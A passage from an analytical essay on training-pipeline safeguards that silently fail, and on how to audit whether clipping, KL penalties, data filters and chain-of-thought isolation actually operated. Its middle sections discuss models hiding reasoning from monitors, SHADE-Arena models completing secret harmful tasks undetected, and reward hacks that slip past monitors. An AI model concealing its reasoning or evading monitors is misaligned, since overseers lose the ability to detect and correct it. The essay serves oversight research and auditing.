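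This was the easiest of the DeepSpeed defects to notice when it occurred, because the loss became NaN. It was also the rarest in practice. The code behaves correctly until a norm overflows, so a developer could train for months without seeing a problem.

### Wrong norms in distributed code

Other defects in the same library affected the norm that clipping and logging rely on. Large models are often trained with tensor parallelism, which splits some weights across several devices and keeps full copies of others on each device. To get the total norm, the program must count every part of a split weight but only one copy of a duplicated weight. DeepSpeed put both types into one flattened list and decided whether to count the list as a whole, so it could not handle both types correctly. *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* links this error to convergence problems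 and to users' worries that changing the number of devices would interfere with their experiments.

A separate defect involved BF16, a format that doesn't need the loss scaling some other 16-bit formats use. DeepSpeed never multiplied the loss, but as Masahiro Tanaka found in DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0*, one part of the program still divided the gradients by 65,536. The program also failed to clear old gradients after each update, so they accumulated.

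If a gradient is mistakenly divided by 65,536 before its norm is compared with a clipping threshold of 1, clipping acts only when the true norm exceeds 65,536. Adam's normalization cancels much of the error, but not for small gradient entries. An entry of 0.0001 shrinks to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, well below Adam's epsilon of 10⁻⁸, which reduces the weight's update to about 13% of its normal size.

In one case the safeguard worked but the log was wrong. When some users' programs clipped gradients with CPU offloading on, DeepSpeed still calculated the reported norm from the unclipped gradients, so someone who used that norm to check clipping would have concluded that it had failed. Naveenraj Kamalakannan corrected the calculation in DeepSpeed's *Update grad norm calculation for CPU offload*.

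### A default that cancelled the user's limit

Unsloth is a library for fine-tuning language models, and MLX is Apple's software for running such models on its own chips. In May 2026, *Adds the MLX training path used by Studio on Apple Silicon* (mmathew23, 2026) gave Unsloth's MLX trainer a second kind of clipping, value clipping, which limits each entry of the gradient separately. Value clipping was on by default. If a user also set a norm limit, the trainer printed a notice that it was ignoring that limit and set it to zero.

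Value clipping was preferred for practical reasons. A norm depends on every entry of the gradient, so computing it takes extra memory, and in this trainer it also prevented an optimization that makes training faster. But value clipping can change the gradient's direction, while norm clipping only shortens the gradient. With a limit of 1, norm clipping turns the gradient (3, 0.5) into about (0.99, 0.16), and value clipping turns it into (1, 0.5). In a large model, a value limit can also leave a gradient with a large norm unclipped. The contributors raised the default value limit from 1 to 5 before merging the change. A gradient with a million entries of 0.01 each has norm 10, so the user's norm limit of 1 would have shrunk it tenfold, but a value limit of 5 leaves it unchanged.

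An automated review before the merge had warned that users who set only the norm limit, a common training setting, would not get norm clipping unless they also found the other setting and turned it off. The maintainers afterwards changed the default value but left the override in place. The trainer also continued to log a gradient norm, reconstructed from Adam's running averages, so users still saw the number they associate with norm clipping even when clipping was inactive.

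The override went in on 14 May, and a redesigned version had replaced it by 19 May. Unsloth's developers noticed a problem when a quick test began to fail on a Mac. The test trains a 270-million-parameter model for seven steps on one sentence containing the name "Unsloth" and checks that the model repeats the name. The test passed on an Nvidia processor, but on the Mac the model output "5 lbs!" even though the loss had fallen almost to zero.

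danielhanchen (2026), in *max_grad_value default off, honor user max_grad_norm*, first attributed the gibberish to the override. A longer investigation did not bear this out. danielhanchen, in *7-probe MLX vs HF bisection + Mac M1 workflow*, reported that the Nvidia version produced the name with every clipping setting tested, and concluded that clipping could not explain the difference. Suspicion then fell on a correction in Adam that the same update had switched on. The developers turned it off, on, off and on again as new results came in. With the correction on, the first random seed they tried failed after 7 steps, passed after 15, 20 and 30, and failed again after 50. Another seed reached a loss of zero after 30 steps and still produced the wrong text.

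The test was therefore too erratic to show whether the override did any harm. Over 13 seeds, it passed 4 times with the value limit of 5 and 6 times with a norm limit of 1, a difference that could easily be chance. The test did lead to the discovery of a real override, but there is no good evidence that the override damaged a model.

The first repair also nearly reinstated the defect. It originally turned value clipping off by default, but danielhanchen later restored a default of 1 because it used fewer resources and did slightly better in the 13-seed comparison. The automated reviewer pointed out that this would again set a user's norm limit to zero. The replacement applies the default value limit only if the user has set neither limit.

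### A KL coefficient without a KL term

In the Unsloth case, the program overrode a limit that the user had set. A KL penalty can also be missing because its coefficient and its switch are separate settings. In verl, a KL penalty can be applied to the reward or to the loss, and each has its own switch and coefficient. The documentation lists both coefficients as 0.001 by default and both switches as off. A user who raises the loss coefficient to 0.01 but leaves both switches off trains without a penalty, even though the configuration appears to set one. A user who turns on only the reward switch but changes only the loss coefficient gets a reward penalty with the default coefficient of 0.001, whatever value they enter.

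TRL's GRPO trainer controls the KL penalty with a single coefficient, and setting it to zero turns the penalty off. This avoids a conflict between two settings, but the default depends on the TRL version. It was 0.04 when the trainer first appeared and later became zero, so a script that never sets the coefficient trains with the penalty under one release and without it under another. The missing penalty is easy to overlook because the KL divergence disappears from the log instead of showing a suspicious value.

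Gradient-norm clipping has a similar dependency in DeepSpeed, which has a setting that skips computing the norm. According to the documentation, users should disable the computation only when clipping is off, so they are partly responsible for keeping the two settings consistent.

These are possible misconfigurations, not reported incidents, so nothing is known about how often they occur or how much harm they have done. They are easier to rule out than most faults in this section. The program loads the reference policy only if it needs it, and loading it takes a noticeable amount of memory. If that memory isn't in use, no KL penalty against that policy is acting. Memory use doesn't prove that a penalty is active, though, because the program may use the reference policy only for logging or for a loss whose expected gradient is zero.

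### Reward code that could read the chain of thought

The most widely discussed cases concern the rule that hides the chain of thought from the reward function so that developers can still read it for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing its stated practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

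Two separate errors then broke the rule. In the system card for the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the reward had taken the chain of thought into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and they were concentrated late in training. The small share is only partly reassuring, because developers would most want to see unguarded reasoning on these tasks, and later training has less chance of undoing what a model learns near the end.

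In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected customers. Reward code could read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from environments for using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

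The larger error persisted through the training of three models. Anthropic's earlier figure of 0.01% covered only the leak it reported at the time, while a second leak was affecting the same model. Redwood Research argues that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to rework its process so that the chain of thought could not reach the reward again. Redwood also counts an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, in which the chain of thought reached the oversight signal, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. No test of the code could have found a fault in that case because the safeguard was never clearly specified.

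Before training, Anthropic reviewed its environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward, and it found and fixed numerous problems. But an environment can pass the reward function more text than it should even if its task is sensible, its reward matches the prompt and it has no exploitable loophole.

The harm depends on the type of reward. A program that reads the final answer from a fixed place may receive the reasoning and ignore it. A reward model trained on human preferences scores whatever text it gets, and Anthropic confirms that the affected reward code included such models in some cases. The reward could therefore have depended on the reasoning in 8% of episodes, but it may have done so in far fewer.

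Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. To test for hidden codes in Opus 4.6's reasoning, Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase. The two copies scored very similarly on a mathematics competition, so the original wording probably carried no hidden information that mattered for solving the problems. A later test on Mythos Preview had a similar result. But a model that simply stops mentioning certain thoughts would also pass this test.

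The SHADE-Arena evaluation gives a model an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one, and a monitor looks for signs of the harmful one. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models.

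Both changes appeared in models affected by the error. They would be expected if training had taught the models to leave things out, but also if the models were more capable. Anthropic offered a further explanation for Opus 4.6. The company starts new models on reasoning text from older ones, and the newer models sometimes write text resembling their reasoning in their answers. Telling these explanations apart would require a version of the same model trained without the error.

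Repairing the code does not necessarily end the effect, because new models start from older models' text. According to Anthropic, the chain of models trained on each other's transcripts goes back to some whose training did discourage harmful content in the reasoning.

### OpenAI's graders and the dispute over small effects

OpenAI made a similar mistake. It disclosed that some of its language-model graders had been able to read its models' chains of thought. Redwood Research, in its essay on the Anthropic incidents, had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently keeping them free from such pressure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that detects this kind of exposure automatically and running it on past training runs. These details come from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of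 accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examines OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI had shared a draft with Redwood and added information in response to its questions.

OpenAI concluded from three kinds of evidence that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on how well the reasoning could be monitored. First, graders with access to the chain of thought agreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. Second, monitorability scores, which measure how well a reader can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected. Third, OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one exposed more samples than the training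 of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change.

This evidence rules out a large effect. Redwood Research estimates that the evidence reduced its concern about deploying the affected models by about 80%. The remaining disagreement is about effects too small for these measurements to detect.

Comparing graders can miss small effects. Redwood suggests that two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts alone. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores, the comparison would not show it. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens in trajectories whose score depended on the reasoning. Redwood says this could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure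 degrades a chain of thought. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

A weak influence can matter if it always pushes in the same direction, as clipping did in the experiment with coin-flip rewards. Redwood assumes that a penalty responsible for one ten-thousandth of the variation in the reward affects training about as much as full pressure on one ten-thousandth of the trajectories. It bases this on simple policy gradients with small learning rates, and says that companies with large training runs probably know better whether it is true.

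Redwood illustrates the worry with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, which make up 1.5% of the total, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The penalty then applies to 15 trajectories in a million. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times as high, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) At an average of 10,000 tokens per trajectory, a run of ten trillion tokens contains a billion trajectories, and 15,000 of them would carry the penalty. The model might learn to stop mentioning a wish for power, while its reasoning about everything else and its monitorability score would stay the same.

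OpenAI's staff told Redwood that the training was unlikely to have suppressed evidence of this kind, but could not share their reasons. Redwood agrees, and puts the probability at around 3%. Even if the training did suppress such evidence, Redwood expects that the chain of thought would usually reveal an attempt at a damaging action. Developers would, however, lose an early sign that a model has goals they did not intend.

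The deliberate grading experiments are the best part of OpenAI's case because they vary the exposure directly. Their weakness is the choice of properties, since a model may need far fewer examples to drop a rare remark than to change its general style of reasoning. Redwood suggests repeating the experiments with rare remarks as the target. It also proposes measuring the average difference between scores with and without access to the reasoning across several prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would be more useful than the rate of agreement because it would show how much of the training signal came from the reasoning.

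Redwood Research also warns companies and outside critics against focusing too much on accidental exposure of reasoning to the reward, since text inherited from older models and training pressure on the answers may matter more. Even if developers fix the rule on what goes into the reward, the model's reasoning can still hide what they want to see.

### A leaky filter and a missing dataset

An older case is the data filter described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The filter was meant to remove training text that overlapped with the test sets, but a bug made it remove only some of the overlaps it had detected. The researchers found the bug after they had trained the model, and retraining it would have cost too much.

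They estimated the harm by removing the overlapping questions from each test set and scoring the model again. For most test sets, the result hardly changed. They left out several language-modelling tests because almost all of the text was in the training data. They acknowledge that the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the ones they removed, which could hide an advantage from having seen the answers.

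The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a safeguard that was missing altogether. Early versions of the model followed harmful instructions too readily when they appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Late in development, Anthropic realized that it had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to reduce this behaviour. Further work brought the model roughly into line with others the company had released. Tests before release could reveal the problem because the dataset was meant to change visible behaviour, whereas a missing limit on the gradient has no characteristic symptom.

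### What the causes have in common

Defaults and overrides are the simplest cause. The Unsloth trainer and verl's separate switches both allow a configuration file to contain a limit that the program doesn't apply. The file alone may not reveal this, because the setting that disables the limit may be one the user never wrote down. The reliable record is the configuration after the program has filled in defaults and resolved conflicts.

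Distributed code fails differently because different code handles the same setting depending on the other settings. DeepSpeed's optimizer has four stages (0 to 3), offloading can be on or off, a batch can have one micro-step or several, and there are three common number formats. These options alone give 48 combinations. Each defect in this section affected only some of them, so people who trained with other combinations had no reason to report a problem. This is also why Limozin and Cho's method of comparing two combinations that should give the same result was so effective.

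Redwood Research guesses that groups were building environments in parallel, which would give the failure of reward isolation an organizational cause. The guess fits the pattern of exposure, which affected whole categories of environment and was absent from the rest. A shared training loop can correctly restrict the reward's inputs while an individual environment still passes the full transcript to its own scoring code. Each group can then assume that another is responsible for the restriction.

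Several of these defects also persisted after a warning. Someone had identified the dropped gradients in a comment, an automated reviewer had described the Unsloth override, and Anthropic had already found one leak into the reward when training Opus 4.6. The defects remained at least partly because nobody acted on the warnings in all the code they applied to. Fixes could also introduce faults. The change that dropped DeepSpeed's gradients was itself a fix, and another proposed fix would have brought back Unsloth's override.

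### Why these cases don't give a rate

These cases don't show how common inoperative safeguards are, because neither the repositories nor the companies' reports provide a total to compare them against, such as the number of training runs that used a given safeguard in a given configuration. For example, DeepSpeed's fixes don't show how many people trained with offloading and several micro-steps while the defect existed. The figures of 8% and 1.5% are shares of episodes or trajectories within affected training, not failure rates for safeguards.

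The numerator is also incomplete, and it is more likely to miss faults with subtle symptoms. Users report a loss of NaN, but a gradient norm that is half its proper size looks like a stable run. Suppose 100 pipelines have a fault of the first kind and 100 have one of the second, and developers discover 90% of the obvious faults but 5% of the subtle ones. The public record would contain 90 obvious faults and 5 subtle ones, although both are equally common. Known durations have the same bias, because a fault enters the record only once someone has found it.

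Disclosure also affects which cases appear here. Anyone can read the history of an open-source library, but a company chooses which of its internal errors to describe. Anthropic and OpenAI are included because they disclosed their mistakes. A developer with no published incidents may have had fewer, looked for them less carefully or chosen not to report them. Cebere and colleagues' test of privacy libraries came closer to measuring how often faults occur, because they examined a known set of programs instead of relying on reports. Their count still covers only the libraries they selected and the faults their method could detect.

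## What audits of training pipelines should ask for

An auditor of a single training run needs to know whether the safeguards in that run worked, not how common faults are in general. Financial and security auditors face a similar question about companies' internal procedures. Their standards separate whether a procedure is designed well from whether it operates as designed, and this distinction also fits training code.

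### Design and operation

In auditing, a control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as requiring two managers to sign every payment above $10,000. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing US-listed companies' controls over financial reporting, tells auditors to test both design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control is effective in design if it would achieve its purpose when people operate it as prescribed, and effective in operation if it actually operates that way. The two-signature rule may be well designed but not operate effectively because the cashier regularly pays on one signature. The American accountants' institute, AICPA (2019), includes both properties in its definition of an audit of these controls.

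The PCAOB also ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff produces the least, followed by watching them work, then inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again produces the most. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective.

SOC 2, a common type of security report on how a company protects its customers' data, comes in two forms. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, usually several months. Financial auditors give their opinion as of a single date, although the PCAOB counts testing over a longer period as stronger evidence. For a training run, the relevant question is whether the safeguards worked throughout, as in a Type 2 report, because every update builds on the ones before it. A safeguard that worked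 on the last day may have been off during an earlier week that shaped the model.

### What code review can establish

A reviewer can mostly answer the design question by reading the code and the configuration file. They can check that the formula clips at the right ratio, that the clipping call comes before the optimizer step, and that the filter compares documents with the right list. But they must assume that the run used this code, that no default overrode the setting, and that earlier steps passed on the right inputs. The Unsloth override and DeepSpeed's lost gradients show how such assumptions fail.

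Code review is much better at proving that a safeguard did not work than that it did. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. For example, if the settings and code keep every importance ratio at 1, the auditor can conclude without further testing that ratio clipping had no effect.

Anthropic says it has not measured how effective its review of Claude Mythos Preview's training environments was, and it knows that some faulty environments got through. The problems it fixed show that people carried out the review, but not how many faults they missed. To estimate how many the reviewers miss, Anthropic could add deliberately faulty environments to the queue and count how many they catch.

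### The evidence to request

For each safeguard, an auditor should request the resolved configuration of the actual run, a count of how often the safeguard acted, the result of a test that injects a violation into the production path and, where feasible, an ablation. The table lists the first three.

| Safeguard | Resolved configuration | Count over the run | Injected violation and expected result |
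|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | Clipping limits, type of loss, updates per batch, source of πold | Gradients removed, out of tokens with a nonzero advantage, for each update position | Token beyond the limit: no gradient from the clipped objective |
| KL penalty | Coefficient, switches, estimator, place in the reward or the loss | Size of the penalty's gradient relative to the reward's, at regular intervals | Policy moved away from the reference, all rewards zero: divergence falls |
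| Gradient-norm clipping | Threshold after overrides, offloading and parallelism settings | Steps clipped, out of all optimizer steps, with the largest norm | Loss multiplied by 1,000: gradient at the optimizer has the threshold length |
| Data filter | Filter version, blocklist size, path of the files that the trainer read | Documents removed, out of documents seen, and documents the trainer loaded | Marked document: absent from the training files, while a harmless one is present |
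| Rule on the reward's input | Version of each environment's reward code and the fields it receives | Episodes with reasoning in the reward's input, out of episodes checked, for each environment | Altered reasoning: score unchanged apart from noise |

The training program should save its resolved configuration and an identifier for the exact code version at launch, after it has filled in defaults and settled conflicts, because a file assembled later may describe a different run. Long runs stop and restart, and developers may change settings in between, so the auditor needs a record for every restart. The auditor can then tell which safeguards could act and during which parts of the run.

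An auditor can use a count of interventions to confirm that a safeguard acted, provided the auditor has read the line of code that computes the count. The auditor also needs the total number of items the safeguard checked. For a filter, the auditor should compare that total with the number of documents read during training, since some may never have gone through the filter. The count can't show how many violations the safeguard missed.

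If the safeguard never triggered during the run, the injected violation shows whether it was working but had nothing to catch, or was not working at all. If it did trigger during the run but missed the injected violation, this suggests that it works on some paths but not on others. For instance, a filter may process web pages correctly but never receive documents from a second source.

A test covers only the code in use when the test was run. Financial auditors face the same problem when they test a control in September and give an opinion as of December. The PCAOB requires them to decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months, based partly on the length of the gap and what has changed. In a training run, developers could repeat the injected violations whenever the code, the configuration or the number of devices changes. If the identifiers stay the same, one test supports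 a conclusion about a much longer part of the run.

Whether an auditor needs an ablation depends on what the developer claims. "We clipped gradients at 1 throughout the run" is a claim about operation, which the other three items can support. "The model doesn't know how to make this pathogen because we filtered its training data" is a claim that the filter was binding. Supporting it requires comparing the model with one trained on unfiltered data, perhaps a smaller one. Testing the finished model's knowledge can refute the claim, but if the model lacks that knowledge, the cause may be something other than the filter.

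An auditor can also trace one case through the whole pipeline. Financial auditors do this in what the PCAOB calls a walkthrough, following a single transaction from its origin to the company's financial records with the same documents and systems the staff use. In a training pipeline, the auditor could follow one answer from the prompt to the optimizer and ask for the exact text that the reward function received, the score, the advantage, the stored and current log-probabilities, and the length of the batch's gradient before and after clipping. The auditor can recalculate most of these numbers independently. If the stored log-probability of a token is −2.30 and the current one is −2.00, its importance ratio is e^0.30, or about 1.35. With a limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, clipping should have kept that token from contributing to the objective's gradient.

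### How many episodes to examine

Some checks can't cover every episode because a person has to read the text or a reward model has to score it again, so the auditor draws a random sample. If a share p of episodes is faulty, n independent samples miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of faulty episodes | Probability that 100 samples miss the fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
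|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0002 | 36 |
| 1.5% | 0.22 | 199 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | about 30,000 |

The shares in the table come from the disclosed cases in which reward code or graders could read the chain of thought. Redwood Research suggests that an audit of 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% exposure, and the arithmetic supports this. The same audit would have had about a one-in-five chance of missing OpenAI's 1.5% exposure, and at most a 1% chance of finding Anthropic's smaller exposure, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

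These figures assume that the reader recognizes every faulty case. If the reader notices only half of them, the detectable share falls from 8% to 4%, and the probability that 100 samples miss the fault rises from 0.0002 to 0.017. More samples won't help a reader who doesn't know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault. Redwood Research adds the condition that someone must have told the reader this, and suspects that miscommunication may have been part of the problem at Anthropic.

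If an auditor finds no faults in n sampled episodes, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 100 clean episodes, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of episodes are faulty, which in a run of ten million could still mean 300,000 faulty ones. After 30,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.01%, or 1,000 episodes.

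The bound holds only if the samples are independent. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and scores them all with the same reward code. If an auditor reads eight answers to each of 100 prompts and the fault depends on the prompt's environment, the 800 answers carry little more information than 100 would. Reading one answer to each of 800 prompts is better.

### Sampling by environment and by stage

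Faults in reward code usually affect whole environments, since every episode from an environment runs through the same program. Anthropic's larger error, for example, affected a small set of STEM tasks and two other groups of environments. Suppose the STEM tasks had made up 0.2% of all episodes. A random sample of a hundred episodes would have had an 82% chance of missing them. If it had, a developer who repaired only the environments where the sample found the fault would have left the STEM tasks broken.

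Sampling each environment separately ensures that an audit includes episodes from small environments, which a random sample of the whole run can miss. Suppose a run uses 1,000 environments, and one of them, which supplies 0.01% of the episodes, always passes the chain of thought to the reward. A sample of one episode from each environment will include a faulty episode, whereas 1,000 episodes drawn at random from the whole run have only about a 10% chance of including one.

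The advantage is smaller if the fault appears only under certain conditions within an environment. If it affects one in ten of that environment's episodes, the auditor needs 29 episodes from each environment, or 29,000 in total, for a 95% chance of finding it. Random sampling would take about 300,000. Anthropic's smaller leak may have been of this sort, because it affected only one kind of request.

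To estimate the share of faulty episodes from a sample with equal numbers from each environment, the auditor has to weight each result by the number of episodes that environment contributed. One faulty environment in 1,000 is 0.1% of environments, but it may supply 0.01% of the episodes or 8%. The developer must therefore also provide the episode count for each environment.

Auditors can also sample stages of training separately. Redwood Research suggests focusing some of the audit on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller leak was concentrated. If a fault affects 1% of the episodes in the last hundredth of a run, it affects 0.01% of the run. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 300 samples from that last hundredth, or about 30,000 from the whole run.

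If the pipeline stores every reward input, a program can search all of them for the text of the chain of thought, so auditors don't have to rely on a sample. The program may still miss reasoning that appears in another form, such as a summary. Planting such cases among the inputs can help auditors estimate how often this happens. By the 3/n rule, if the program finds all of 30 planted cases, its miss rate on similar cases is probably below 10%.

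The bound applies only to the kinds of cases that were planted. When Anthropic tested part of its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor did not reliably detect some hacks in which the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or one in which a confidently stated wrong answer convinced the grader. It also passed a hack that the prompt had described as permissible. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the missed cases as well as the detection rate.

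### The access that evaluators have

All of this evidence is inside the developer's systems, and much of it is hard to see once training ends. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is insufficient, partly because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model. This is especially true of safeguards on training updates, because someone with only the finished model can't tell whether training clipped its gradients.

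Outside evaluators gained much deeper access in 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' prompts and configuration details, and internal documentation, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They assessed the system as it stood up to 21 July, excluding changes OpenAI was already making, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their testing began.

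One of their main aims was to estimate what fraction of the agents' activity the system monitored. This is the denominator problem again, because a monitor that detects nearly everything in the runs it reads still misses the runs that never reach it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

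OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of the assessments come close to the audit described here. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records from it, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them.

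With this access, METR could probably do the sampling described above, at least for that run. But its published aim is to find misbehaviour, and a run with a broken safeguard may contain none that anyone can recognize. Checking the safeguards would also require the reward inputs, the resolved configuration and permission to inject violations into the production code. The published descriptions include no commitment to provide these, although OpenAI says assessors may receive source code and training data if their evaluation needs them.

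NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the OpenAI programme is too restrictive and falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. Transluce, one of the assessors, also distinguishes its access from an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce's staff can request more access as they go, while OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

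Limits on what an evaluator may see are more serious than limits on what it may publish. Under PCAOB's standard, an auditor whose scope is restricted must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. The AI evaluators' agreements rely on disclosure instead. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a reader should treat a declined request as missing evidence, even if the rest of the assessment is favourable.

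Statements by staff need similar caution. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation makes the company answerable for the statement but does not verify it. Financial auditors also obtain written statements from management, in addition to doing their own tests.

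### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health and security. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter calls for safety mitigations, such as filtering training data, that are appropriate and sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. Signatories must report to the Commission's AI Office what their mitigations are, how they meet this requirement, and what their limitations are.

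The Code thus calls for more than a list of safeguards, but leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer. It doesn't prescribe activation counts, injected violations or ablations for parts of a training pipeline. Its requirements for external evaluation concern the model, so an evaluator could meet them without examining the code that trained it. The Code also covers only mitigations for systemic risks. These clearly include a data filter for hazardous biology, but probably not ratio clipping, which mainly keeps training stable.

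The Act itself gives the Commission stronger powers. If a developer's documents are insufficient to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to it by technical means, including source code. Source code would show how a safeguard was designed, but the Commission would also have to request the records of the training run to find out whether the safeguard operated.

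### Objections

The most practical objection is the staff time required. Redwood Research estimates that it should have taken Anthropic a few person-hours to notice the exposure in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that catches such environments fairly reliably before training. Redwood made this estimate from outside the company and already knew which fault to look for, so a search for unknown faults would take longer. Even several times as much work would be modest for a company that trains frontier models.

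Ablating one safeguard on a large model can take tens of thousands of GPU hours. The PCAOB lets auditors match the evidence to the risk, and doesn't require tests of controls whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material error. Training audits could sensibly do the same by requesting configurations and counts for every safeguard, tests with injected violations for those whose failure could damage the model or mislead its evaluators, and ablations only for claims that a safeguard changed the result.

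Companies also object that the evidence contains trade secrets. For this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

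Much of the evidence proposed here reveals less than a training recipe would. Competitors would learn almost nothing from "The filter removed the marked document" or "no score changed when we altered the reasoning." The resolved configuration is sensitive, but an auditor can read it on site and publish only whether each safeguard was able to act. Another option is the arrangement in Transluce's agreement, under which the committee that oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report and the public receives a redacted one.

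Redactions still mean that readers have to rely on trust. In its review of OpenAI's evidence about the graders, Redwood Research says the case is very reasonable if readers assume that the missing facts support OpenAI, somewhat weaker if they disregard every claim without published support, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI reported selectively. An independent auditor who has seen the withheld facts can narrow these differences, but only if the auditor may say whether the facts support the conclusion.

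Developers may also optimize whatever auditors measure. If an audit treated a clip fraction of zero as a failure, a developer could narrow the clipping interval until the number rose, which might make training worse. Auditors should therefore set no target for counts and check only whether the count, the configuration and the test result are consistent. Injected violations can also become predictable. A filter could learn to recognize the auditor's usual marker and miss everything else. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't anticipate them. Auditors of training pipelines can likewise choose new markers, environments and training stages each time.

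The danger is greater for monitors that judge the model's behaviour, because training against them can teach the model to evade them. Anthropic says it treats its training monitors, audits and deployment monitoring like a held-out test set. When one of them reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a separate evaluation that recreates it and tests fixes there. This keeps developers from adjusting a fix until the monitor stops flagging the problem, though the monitors' findings still influence which fixes Anthropic makes.

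Finally, an audit could raise false alarms about working safeguards that were never triggered. A gradient threshold that no gradient reached in 80,000 steps is not a defect if the clipping call passes its injected-violation test. Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether the control could fail to stop an error, not on whether an error has occurred. By the same reasoning, whether a data filter is faulty depends on whether it can remove bad data, even if the training data happened to contain none.

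Inoperative safeguards can be harmless. In a pipeline that makes one update per batch, ratio clipping has no effect, but the developers may know this and rely on a small learning rate or another limit. The PCAOB allows auditors to consider such compensating controls if the controls are precise enough to catch a significant error. The auditor can then record that clipping is inoperative and that the developers don't rely on it, and request evidence for the limit they use instead.
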